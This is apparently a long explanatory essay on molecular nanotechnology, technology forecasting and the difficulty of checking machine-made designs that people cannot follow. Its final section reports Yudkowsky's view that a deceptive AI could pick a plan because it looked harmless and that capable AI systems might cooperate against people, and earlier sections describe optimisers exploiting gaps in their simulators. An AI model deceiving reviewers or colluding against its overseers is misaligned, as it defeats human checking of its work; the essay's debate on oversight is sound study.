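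Some of these weaknesses have faded quickly. Nicholas Runcie and his colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o correctly answered only 7 percent of their questions about molecular structure. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, got between 28 and 59 percent right, and did better when it reasoned for longer. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. All the questions had known answers, so a high score shows that a model has learned a great deal of chemistry, but not that it can predict whether an untried machine will work.

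### Whether thought can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to go far beyond anything in biology. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they start from the limits of natural selection, which mostly builds on small, immediately useful changes. In a giraffe, for example, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the whole neck and back up, a distance of about 4.6 metres. An engineer would reroute it, but evolution would need several changes that have no benefit on their own.

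Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about materials. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of about half an attojoule (5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), or 120 times the thermal energy *kT*. The forces that hold a folded protein together are at least ten times weaker, so heat can disturb them much more easily. They think evolution favours weak forces because a small change to a protein then often produces another useful protein, but a deliberate designer could use stronger materials.

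Their main example is an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum sphere about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that holds gas at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might fail, and say that a first attempt at something so new and complex almost certainly has problems. But they think only one of the many possible designs has to work. They consider finding it "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and do not expect testing to take very long.

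The argument makes it plausible that much better molecular machines are possible, but it does not show that a shortage of thought is the main obstacle. In an online debate, the head of a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology argued that the necessary data do not exist yet. Simulations of some reactions for building diamond had given very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory, the critic said, and an AI that learned only from such simulations could not tell which effects they had left out. The critic compared this to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which a billion years of thought would not make easier.

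Part of this criticism goes too far. The critic said that a common method of quantum calculation ignores van der Waals forces completely, but chemists have long had corrections that include them. The comparison with hidden fingers is also too strong, because the known laws of physics greatly restrict how atoms can behave.

Defenders of the cognitive view replied that an AI could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. Engineers cannot predict the swirls in a water pipe, for example, but they can make sure water comes out of the tap. An AI might also find patterns in existing data that people have missed, or plan its experiments so it does not have to stop and think after each one. These suggestions are reasonable, but finding out which designs are predictable usually takes experiments too.

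Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking would take about five hours, but the experiments would still take four years. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only a tenth as many, it could finish in about five months. Faster thinking alone would make the project at most 2.5 times as fast, so most of the possible gain comes from needing fewer experiments.

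Testing is especially valuable for a machine with many new parts. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, and each design has an even chance of working. If an AI designed the whole machine without testing, all ten parts would work only once in 1,024 attempts. If it could test each part separately, it would need about 20 tests on average to find ten that work. To have a 90 percent chance of getting all ten right the first time, it would need each design to have a 99 percent chance of working.

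A laboratory can order the genes for new proteins, grow the proteins in bacteria and test hundreds of them within weeks. Design programs have also improved most in this area. Tests of diamond machinery are much slower, as Moriarty's group found, and nobody had previously recorded how a microscope tip would behave in the group's experiments. A superhuman AI might have foreseen some of the trouble, but it would have lacked those records too.

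People and machines both need data and feedback to learn good judgment, although machines can learn from far more examples and apply what they learn more consistently. When there are no examples of a part to learn from, a program's confidence deserves no more trust than an expert's until somebody has made the part and tested it.

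## What this does to technology forecasts

Forecasters have to judge a technology before anyone has made and tested it, when they have the least experience to guide their intuition. They can be wrong in either direction, as Feynman was in 1959. In a talk that year, he offered two prizes of $1,000, one for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch wide and one for reproducing a page of print at 1/25,000 scale. He did not expect to wait long for winners. The engineer William McLellan surprised him by winning the first prize within a year using ordinary tools. Nobody won the second until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote the opening paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities* at the required size.

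### How intuition enters a forecast

People often judge whether something is feasible by how familiar it seems. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of rocket flight, which most people rejected in the early 1900s even though Newton's mechanics and the energy in rocket fuels were well established. Drexler writes in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that fifty years earlier, people would have laughed at the idea that one machine, the computer, could replace a typewriter, a television, a darkroom and a library. When Shalom Wind of IBM dismissed nanotechnology as "more science fiction than it is science", he described how the idea sounded and gave no reason why it would fail.

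Familiarity can also make people too confident. Someone who has seen tiny robots in a dozen films may find them plausible without knowing any more about how to build one.

A second error is to extend growth in a straight line. Exponential growth bias tends to make people's forecasts too timid when a technology keeps doubling. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has based many of his forecasts on this point. In an interview published as *Kurzweil, Ray*, he says that things may take a little longer than people expect in the very short term, but people go wrong when they project linearly far into the future.

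The opposite mistake is to assume that the doubling will continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil accepts that any one method grows exponentially only until it exhausts its potential, and he expects a new method to take over then, but sometimes none does. The cruising speed of airliners roughly tripled between the DC-3 of 1936 and the Boeing 707 of 1958. Airliners have not become faster since, apart from a few supersonic aircraft that have all been retired.

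Forecasters can also underrate the number of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a technology needs ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A project that needs ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, will fail about two times in three. A forecaster who finds every step likely may still call the whole project likely. The same arithmetic can make a forecast too pessimistic. If ten teams independently try different routes, each with a 10 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A sceptic who examines the teams one at a time may wrongly conclude that success is unlikely.

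In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found both errors by offering people bets on coloured marbles. Most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, which had a 48 percent chance of winning, to a simple bet with a 50 percent chance. They also preferred the simple bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which had a 52 percent chance.

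The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in the foreword to Drexler's book that looking far ahead is like building a tall, slender tower of reasoning. He advised supporting each step in several ways before starting the next. If a project had ten steps, and each step had two independent ways to work, each with a 90 percent chance of success, then each step would succeed 99 percent of the time and the whole project about 90 percent of the time. The second way would help less if both depended on the same thing, such as a microscope tip that nobody can repair.

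These errors can make a predicted date too early or too late, and a single forecast can contain several of them. So if we know only that a forecaster has poor intuition about molecules, we cannot tell whether to make the predicted date earlier or later.

### A library in a speck of dust

Calculation can avoid some of these errors, and Feynman's estimate of storage density is the best-known example in nanotechnology. He assumed that there were 24 million books of interest in the world, each as long as a volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and calculated that they contained about 10¹⁵ bits of information. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit, or 10¹⁷ atoms in total. A typical metal has about 85 atoms in a cubic nanometre, so that many atoms would fill a cube just over a tenth of a millimetre wide. Feynman gave its width as 1/200 of an inch, or 0.13 millimetres, and called it the smallest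 piece of dust the eye can make out.

Feynman said he was describing what the laws of physics allow, and left aside how anyone would do it. DNA, which stores a bit in about 50 atoms, was evidence that his estimate was safe.

Laboratories have since come fairly close. In 2016 researchers at Delft University of Technology stored a paragraph of Feynman's talk in the positions of missing chlorine atoms on a copper surface. They wrote only about a kilobyte, but at that density his library would fit in about 13 square centimetres, the area of a large postage stamp. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored files in DNA at a density of 215 million gigabytes per gram. Feynman's library would weigh 0.6 milligrams in that form and take up about 170 times the volume of his speck.

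Commercial products are much further behind. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It compares Feynman's cube with a two-terabyte microSD card, which holds 1/57 as much information in a storage element that it describes as 0.6 millimetres on each side. It puts the card within a factor of 1,000 of Feynman's cube, but its own figures imply a density about 6,000 times lower. The actual gap is larger still, because the storage element could not be that small. The densest flash chips hold roughly 30 billion bits per square millimetre, so the card needs nearly 600 square millimetres of chip, too much to fit in such a cube. Measured over the whole card, which is 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, the density is about five million times lower than Feynman's.

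Feynman was therefore right about what is possible, but he was much less accurate the one time he gave a date. He imagined telling the librarian at the California Institute of Technology that, in ten years, her 120,000 volumes would fit on a single library card. By his own estimate of a book's length, those volumes contain about 600 gigabytes. The first microSD card that could hold that much went on sale in 2019, fifty years after the date he gave.

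### What exploratory engineering can establish

Feynman's estimate is an early example of what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out what people could build with tools that do not yet exist. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". Exploratory engineering resembles the conceptual first stage of ordinary engineering design, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), but it aims to find a lower bound on what future technology can do. If a design works on paper with generous safety margins, later engineers should be able to do at least as well.

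Drexler's favourite precedent is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published the mathematics of space rockets in 1903. A rocket that starts with mass *m*₀, burns its fuel and ends with mass *m*₁ gains a speed of

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and escaping from the Earth takes 11.2. The starting mass must therefore be *e*^(11.2/4.4), or about 13, times the final mass. If we ignore air resistance and the time spent fighting gravity, a rocket that is 92 percent fuel can leave the Earth. Nobody in 1903 had the metalworking or engineering skill to build one, but the result does not depend on either.

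The result also doesn't show when a technology will be built. Tsiolkovsky's equation would be just as true if the first satellite had been launched in 1930 or 2030 instead of 1957. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what advances to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received generous support. Drexler replied that he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He nevertheless said that large-scale applications within fifteen years would not surprise him.

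A design can be feasible without anyone knowing how to build it. George Whitesides, then head of chemistry at Harvard, said that Drexler's devices might work if somebody built them, but that calling the builder an "assembler" only "gives a name to something you don't know how to do". The missing piece may even be an idea. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* notes that people understood the electrical relay in the 1820s and the concept of a programmed mechanical computer soon afterwards, but built relay computers only much later. It attributes the delay to the lack of a good theory of computation.

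Cost can also keep a physically sound design from being built. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill used known physics and ordinary materials to design space colonies for thousands of people, but nobody has built one. Rockets make exploratory engineering look good because they succeeded. A fair test would also count the sound designs that people never had enough reason to pay for.

Even a claim that a technology is possible can be wrong if the designer has overlooked an important effect. Much of the dispute over molecular manufacturing is about whether this has happened. Exploratory engineering is most convincing when the design has wide margins and nature already does something similar, as with DNA.

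### Dates for an assembler

In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five experts when the first molecular assembler would arrive. The table also includes two later forecasts for similar machines, both discussed in a Foresight Institute review of predicted dates.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley, chemist | 1995 | 2000 |
| Robert Birge, chemist | 1995 | 2005 |
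| John Storrs Hall, computer scientist | 1995 | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler, engineer | 1995 | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner, materials scientist | 1995 | 2025 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2005 | 2025 |
| James Burke, historian of science | 2013 | In general use by 2042 |

Every predicted date except Burke's has passed without a general-purpose assembler. Kurzweil and Burke were predicting machines that could make almost any product cheaply, and no such machine exists. Someone using a looser definition could say that an assembler arrived in 2013, in the middle of the panel's range, with a ring-shaped molecule from David Leigh's group that joins a few amino acids in order.

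Smalley, who later became the best-known sceptic, gave the earliest date. Two years after the *Wired* panel, he told Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that there was "no sensible way of telling" when the field would take off. By 2001 his answer was "never". He knew plenty of chemistry throughout, so his changes of mind suggest that this knowledge did little to constrain his forecasts.

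A forecast date can also depend on its purpose. The Foresight Institute recalls that in 1994 Drexler gave two estimates and called both conservative. He said people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology should plan on waiting 20 years, while people worried that a competitor would get it first should plan on 10. This is sensible advice, but a reader who saw only one number could mistake it for his best guess. Willett (1996), in *Nanotechnology 1996*, put the range of predictions at 15 to 50 years, which extends to 2046.

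*Engines of Creation* concentrated on what was possible and said less about when. In a review, the roboticist Hans Moravec reported that Drexler expected the main developments in under fifty years, or by 2036. The book's other expectations have a mixed record. It described a worldwide system of linked documents, and the World Wide Web appeared a few years later, but Drexler complained in 2006 that the Web still lacked the feature he had considered crucial, an easy way for readers to see the best criticisms of a document. By then he had also abandoned the tiny self-copying assemblers at the centre of the book because he considered them needlessly complex and inefficient.

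One of his 1993 predictions, which Elon University recorded, is easier to score. He expected devices to shrink to molecular size by about 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. The fastest supercomputer of 1993 performed about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would perform about 60 quadrillion. The fastest in 2015, China's Tianhe-2, performed 34 quadrillion and filled a large hall.

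The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was excited by Drexler's *Engines of Creation* when he read it around 1990, wrote in July 2026 that molecular technology keeps improving but has not developed as Drexler predicted. He notes that even people inspired by Drexler ended up with projects that were wetter and more chemical than Drexler had envisioned. Shalizi still admires the book as serious speculation, and thinks that without it real nanotechnology would have come later or not at all. If he is right, the book's forecast was inaccurate but helped bring about a different technology from the one it described.

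### A trillion dollars of what?

Around 2001, officials at the US National Science Foundation predicted that nanotechnology would be worth a trillion dollars a year by about 2015. Whether they were right depends on how one counts and on which sense of "nanotechnology" one uses, because the word has what Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, calls a "strange dual meaning".

The consultancy Lux Research estimated that sales of products containing nanotechnology totaled $731 billion in 2012, and its figure passed $1 trillion within about two years. Another firm, BCC Research, put the 2012 nanotechnology market at $20.7 billion. The 2012 estimates differ by a factor of 35, mainly because Lux counted the full price of finished products. If a manufacturer puts $20 worth of nanoparticle coating on a $20,000 car, counting the full price can add $20,000 to the total instead of $20.

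The forecast came true roughly on time by the broad method of counting but was far too high by the narrow one. Sales from molecular manufacturing, the sense of "nanotechnology" that Drexler had made famous, were zero. A forecast like this is almost impossible to score unless the forecasters say beforehand what they will count.

### How past forecasts have scored

Nanotechnology is only one case, and writers tend to remember the most striking predictions about it. Systematic studies avoid this problem by taking a set of old forecasts and checking each one. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked a panel of experts to judge the list, and reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in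 time, although about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

The success of these computing forecasts counts against the idea that unfamiliar scales ruin forecasts, because computer chips have smaller parts than almost anything else engineers make. Albright attributed this success to steady trends in the underlying technology. A forecaster can extend a reliable trend without an intuition for how a transistor works.

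Solar power forecasts that departed from such a trend underestimated how fast costs would fall. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models of the economy and climate, whose builders choose many of the assumptions about technology. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a decline of 2.6 percent a year reduces a cost by 23 percent, while 15 percent a year reduces it by 80 percent.

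Jing Meng and colleagues compared past expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies with what simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, 2021). Some of the models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its original level. In other models, cost fell steadily over time.

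The researchers then compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer. Both methods underestimated progress in nearly every case. In forecasts for 2030, covering ten technologies, the experts' ranges were also generally narrower than the models', so the experts seem to have been overconfident as well as too cautious about progress.

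Wright's law requires data on past production and costs, which don't exist for assemblers. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, so its poor record in these studies is more worrying for molecular manufacturing than for solar panels. The studies don't show which way that judgement will err, since the energy experts underestimated progress while Kahn and Wiener mostly overestimated it.

### Forecasts of AI

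In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about many subjects. The group underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity. The specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists expected the hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost about $7.50.

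In its 2026 reports, the institute says recent results on tests such as LiveCodeBench Pro suggest that its median AI expert is again substantially underestimating progress. On the hardest problems in that test, which covers competitive programming, the median expert forecast was a top score of 14 percent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. The comparison is not exact, because the test's problems change over time and the two figures may refer to different sets of problems.

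The implications for longer forecasts are less clear. In a survey from spring 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster said 2047. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who are too cautious about test scores may also be too cautious about that date. But a test measures only one step, and they could be underestimating how many others general intelligence requires. The physicists Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer first positioned single atoms at IBM in 1989, before every date the *Wired* panel gave, but this did not bring an assembler much closer.

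### Money and politics

Many poor forecasts may have little to do with how brains evolved, because planners also misjudge roads and bridges, medium-sized objects that human intuition is supposed to handle well. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared predicted and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine projects in ten, and actual costs were on average 28 percent higher than predicted. The errors had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes should have become smaller as planners learned, and concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval. Other researchers think sincere optimism explains more of the pattern.

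Drexler recalls that researchers already working on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. A trillion-dollar forecast helped everyone who used the label. By Drexler's account, they then had a reason to dismiss molecular manufacturing, because they could not deliver what the public expected of it and did not want to be blamed for its imagined dangers. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Congress removed the study before the bill became law, to protect funding for less controversial research.

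The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley attacked Drexler's ideas because he feared for government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of the dangers of nanotechnology in *Wired* in April 2000. The institute grew out of Drexler's vision, so it is not a neutral source. Fear for funding also does not explain where Smalley's objection came from, because he had already described the "fat" and "sticky" fingers and the 60 dimensions of a reaction in his interview with Pescovitz, more than two years before Joy's article. But it may have affected how far he pushed the objection. In 1997 he thought that a robot hand could build with atoms if it had a catalyst or enzyme at the end of its finger, and four years later he ruled assemblers out.

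Incentives do not explain some of the other errors well. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance at the mathematics olympiad had no research programme to protect, and their reputations depended on being accurate. Most of the *Wired* panel worked in or near the field, so they had reason to give early dates, yet their answers differed by 25 years. Paying forecasters only for accuracy would remove the reward for exaggeration, but the panel still would not have known how many steps lay between a single guided reaction and a factory.

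## Checking designs that people cannot follow

Poor intuition can also weaken oversight, because somebody has to decide whether a finished design is safe to use. That decision is especially hard when nobody can explain why the design works. Nordmann argued that technical control can go beyond what people can picture. He called the extreme case "noumenal technology", after Kant's term for things as they are apart from anyone's experience of them.

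### Nordmann's closed boxes

Nordmann's argument starts from the philosopher Günther Anders's claim, made about nuclear weapons, that people can take responsibility for an action only if they could imagine its effects beforehand. Nordmann applies this to technology in general, but the picture he asks for can be as simple as knowing that a switch starts something. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of a streetcar passenger, who doesn't know what makes the car move but could find out, and can count on how it behaves.

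Desktop computers pass this test because a user can treat the machine as a closed box with known inputs and outputs, even though nobody can picture the speed and complexity of its operations. Nordmann makes a similar point about a nuclear reactor in normal operation, which people run with switches and monitors.

A technology becomes hard to check when its workings are hidden and people have nothing else to observe. Tiny free-standing sensors, or artificial bacteria released to clean up pollution, would have no screen or off switch, and people nearby might not know they were there. Nordmann's main example is genetically modified food, because he thinks consumers cannot know where, when or for how long a particular modification acts. He leaves open how much of nanotechnology will be like this.

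The argument is weakest where it depends on imagining size. A regulator judging a sensor needs to know where it goes, how long it lasts and what it does to people's lungs, and laboratories can measure all three. Nordmann partly accepts this when he says the status of free-standing devices depends on whether other technologies can detect and track them.

People can often do without a mental picture of how something works if they can reliably predict what it will do. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane's experiments in 1971. In the meantime, doctors knew from experience what a dose would usually do. An explanation is more useful when conditions change, because it helps people work out which changes matter.

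### A circuit that worked on one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used 100 cells of a chip whose connections were set by a string of 1,800 bits, which allowed about 10⁵⁴² circuits. He tested 50 random circuits on the real chip, bred 50 more from the better ones, adding random changes, and repeated the testing and breeding for about 5,000 generations. At five seconds a trial, the testing took two weeks.

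The circuit had no clock, the regular signal that digital circuits normally use to keep time. Its parts switched in billionths of a second, yet it distinguished intervals about 100,000 times longer. Only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed them in one state.

Thompson had checked the design only by running it, and his tests gave little evidence of how it would work under other conditions. The circuit worked less well on a different part of the same chip, or outside a range of about 10 °C. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much of its behaviour, though not all. He also found a way to address the problem without explaining the circuit. He evolved new circuits on several chips at once, under different conditions, so that a circuit could score well only if it worked on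 all of them.

### Radio chips without familiar parts

Engineers usually design radio chips by combining known components and adjusting their shapes. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that starts from the desired behaviour and uses a program to search for a metal pattern that would produce it. A neural network trained on simulations can predict a pattern's behaviour quickly enough to make the search practical. Karahan and colleagues report that their method produces designs in minutes, and they demonstrated it on complete circuits as well as single structures.

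The patterns look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research at Princeton, said in a press release carried by Wireless Design Online (2025), "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, had a similar experience with a program that uses no neural network. The program, described in Gruet (2026), *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, divides up to seven layers of metal into pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at random, runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change if performance improves. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. The program considers only layouts that existing factories can make, and a commercial manufacturer has produced the chips. Hashemi has designed radio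 chips for nearly 30 years, but he told Gruet that he could not explain why the program's designs were better than his own.

Physicists know the equations that govern the electric and magnetic fields in these chips, and a simulator can calculate the field at every point. But they lack a short explanation, in terms of familiar parts, that would let an engineer predict the effect of a change without running the simulator again. This matters little for an amplifier in a phone, because a manufacturer can measure thousands of copies and a faulty one may only drop a call.

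### Detectors that exploited their simulator

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million arrangements, so the researchers built one adjustable template that can become many of them. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, their program had found more than 50 layouts that outperformed Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same signals.

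The researchers checked these layouts by simulation, and the program sometimes exploited gaps in the check. A detector has to work across a range of frequencies, but the simulator calculated its sensitivity only at selected ones. When the researchers selected too few, the program produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies. They avoided this by using 100 frequencies.

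The comparison with Voyager covered quantum noise and laser noise but not thermal noise. When the researchers calculated thermal noise for their simplified layouts, it was unacceptably high in those with short gaps between mirrors. They reran the optimisation with a minimum gap of five metres instead of ten centimetres, because a longer gap allows a wider beam on each mirror, which reduces the effect of thermal noise.

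Krenn and colleagues also tried to understand the designs by removing parts that made little difference, and they worked out the main principles behind three layouts. Most of the layouts they examined feed light directly into the arms instead of through a central beam splitter. One uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser. Once they understood this arrangement, they saw that keeping two lasers synchronized might be too difficult with current technology, and they suggested splitting the light from one laser instead.

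Simplifying one detector layout, meant for observing the aftermath of neutron star collisions, halved its sensitivity. The number of events a detector can observe grows roughly with the cube of its sensitivity, so the simpler version would detect about an eighth as many.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Sometimes people can learn what a machine has discovered. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), its neural network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

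AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as thousands of numbers, written here as **z**. The researchers looked for a set of weights **v**, most of them zero, that satisfied

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ comes from the line of play that AlphaZero chose and **z**⁻ from a line it rejected. They treated each set of weights as a possible concept. They then showed examples to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and tested it on new ones, to find out whether the concept could be taught. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A further test for novelty removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than two in every hundred.

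Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and worse on two.

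In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to get the opponent to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This left the opponent's king exposed, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the analysis.

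The evidence for learning is encouraging but limited. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from expecting surprising moves. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but it should be at least 0.3 based on their counts of how many concepts improved and worsened. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, though less clearly so.

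*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. They may have learned the new concept without losing the old habit, like scientists who still feel drawn to childhood ideas.

These results are evidence against the strongest species version of the claim, at least in chess, because people could learn some of what a superhuman program had discovered. But the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, and the students were among the best players in the world. AlphaZero also supplied the correct answers, whereas engineers working with an unfamiliar molecular machine would have to get them from experiments.

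### What can stand in for understanding

Physical tests are the most direct substitute for an explanation. If a device passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a molecular machine fails less than once in a billion steps would take three billion successful steps, or only 50 minutes at a million steps a second.

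But a test result applies only to the conditions of the test, as Thompson's circuit showed. A design may also behave differently while it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

Simulation can cover conditions that are too expensive or dangerous to try. A second, independent simulator may catch the first one's mistakes. If each misses one fault in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But people working separately often make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification, and found that several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. A second detector simulator that also left out thermal noise would have passed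 the same bad layouts.

A formal proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. A program much smaller than the proof can check every step, so people only have to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior and whether the model matches reality. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A proof about a molecular machine would need similar assumptions about its surfaces and the stray molecules around it.

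Engineers can also use safety margins to allow for what they don't know. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that its machine-designed devices keep working well despite small variations in manufacture. An engineer can check this without knowing why the shapes work. Margins help only against the kinds of failure engineers have considered. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could withstand the steady push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it in 1940, but its engineers had not allowed for the twisting that tore it apart.

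A stricter approach is to accept only designs that people can follow. Digital engineers already do something like this when they use a clock. It gives signals time to settle before the next part of the circuit reads them, so designers can ignore the messy behaviour in between. Designers can also divide a machine into parts and limit how the parts affect one another. However, they may have to give up the best designs, as Krenn and colleagues did with one detector. People can also wrongly believe they follow a design, especially if its parts look familiar.

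### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Yudkowsky argues that people could not judge a powerful AI's plan by inspecting it, even with plenty of time, because they only partly understand the world it would affect. In his view, a system whose plans people could fully follow would have to be weaker than people at that kind of problem. His example is someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner but cannot tell why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they do not know. A deceptive AI could also choose a plan because it looked harmless.

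The usual reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 2020 researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, but a computer can check their answer by multiplication in a fraction of a second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky's claim does not fit experience in research and development, where checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field. The thirteenth-century owner could check that the air conditioner works, given a power supply, by switching it on and feeling the cold air.

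Each side is right about a different kind of check. Multiplying the factors shows whether they are correct, and feeling the air shows whether the machine cools. But to establish that a machine does no harm, a reviewer has to consider everything it might do, wherever it goes and for as long as it lasts.

A design can pass accurate safety checks and still do serious harm. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in the home than earlier refrigerants because they did not burn and were hardly poisonous. Chemists knew exactly what the molecules were, and their safety checks gave correct results. But the checks did not cover the gases' effect on ozone high in the atmosphere, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy it.

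Reviewers can reject any AI design that does not come with a proof, a test or an explanation they can check. Yudkowsky thinks that no plan powerful enough to keep other people from building a dangerous AI would meet this standard. He may be right about that task, but some answers are easy to check even though they are extremely hard to find, such as the prime factors of a large number. A second AI could help with the checking, although Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently capable systems might cooperate against people.

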